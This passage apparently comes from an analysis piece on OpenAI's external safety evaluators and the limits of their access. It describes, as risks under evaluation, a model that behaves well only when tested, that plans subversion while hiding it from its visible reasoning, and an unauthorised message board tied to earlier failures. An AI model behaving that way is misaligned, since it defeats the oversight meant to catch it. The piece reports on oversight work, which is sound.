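Apollo's assignment comes closest to addressing the problem of a system that behaves well only when tested. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim matters because, if a model could plan subversion without revealing it in its reasoning, the absence of known attempts would be much weaker evidence that none had occurred.

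Critics say the agreements give the evaluators far less access than an employee has. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

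That last omission matters most for staged release, because the July failures were partly procedural. A person reading staff messages in June might have learned about the unauthorised message board even if every formal test looked normal. An evaluator who examines one training run or one set of tests could do excellent work without hearing about such a warning.

OpenAI responds that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for asking OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Apollo's terms are also better in one respect than those of the summer's monitoring review, in which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their summary. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and it can say publicly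 if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told it.
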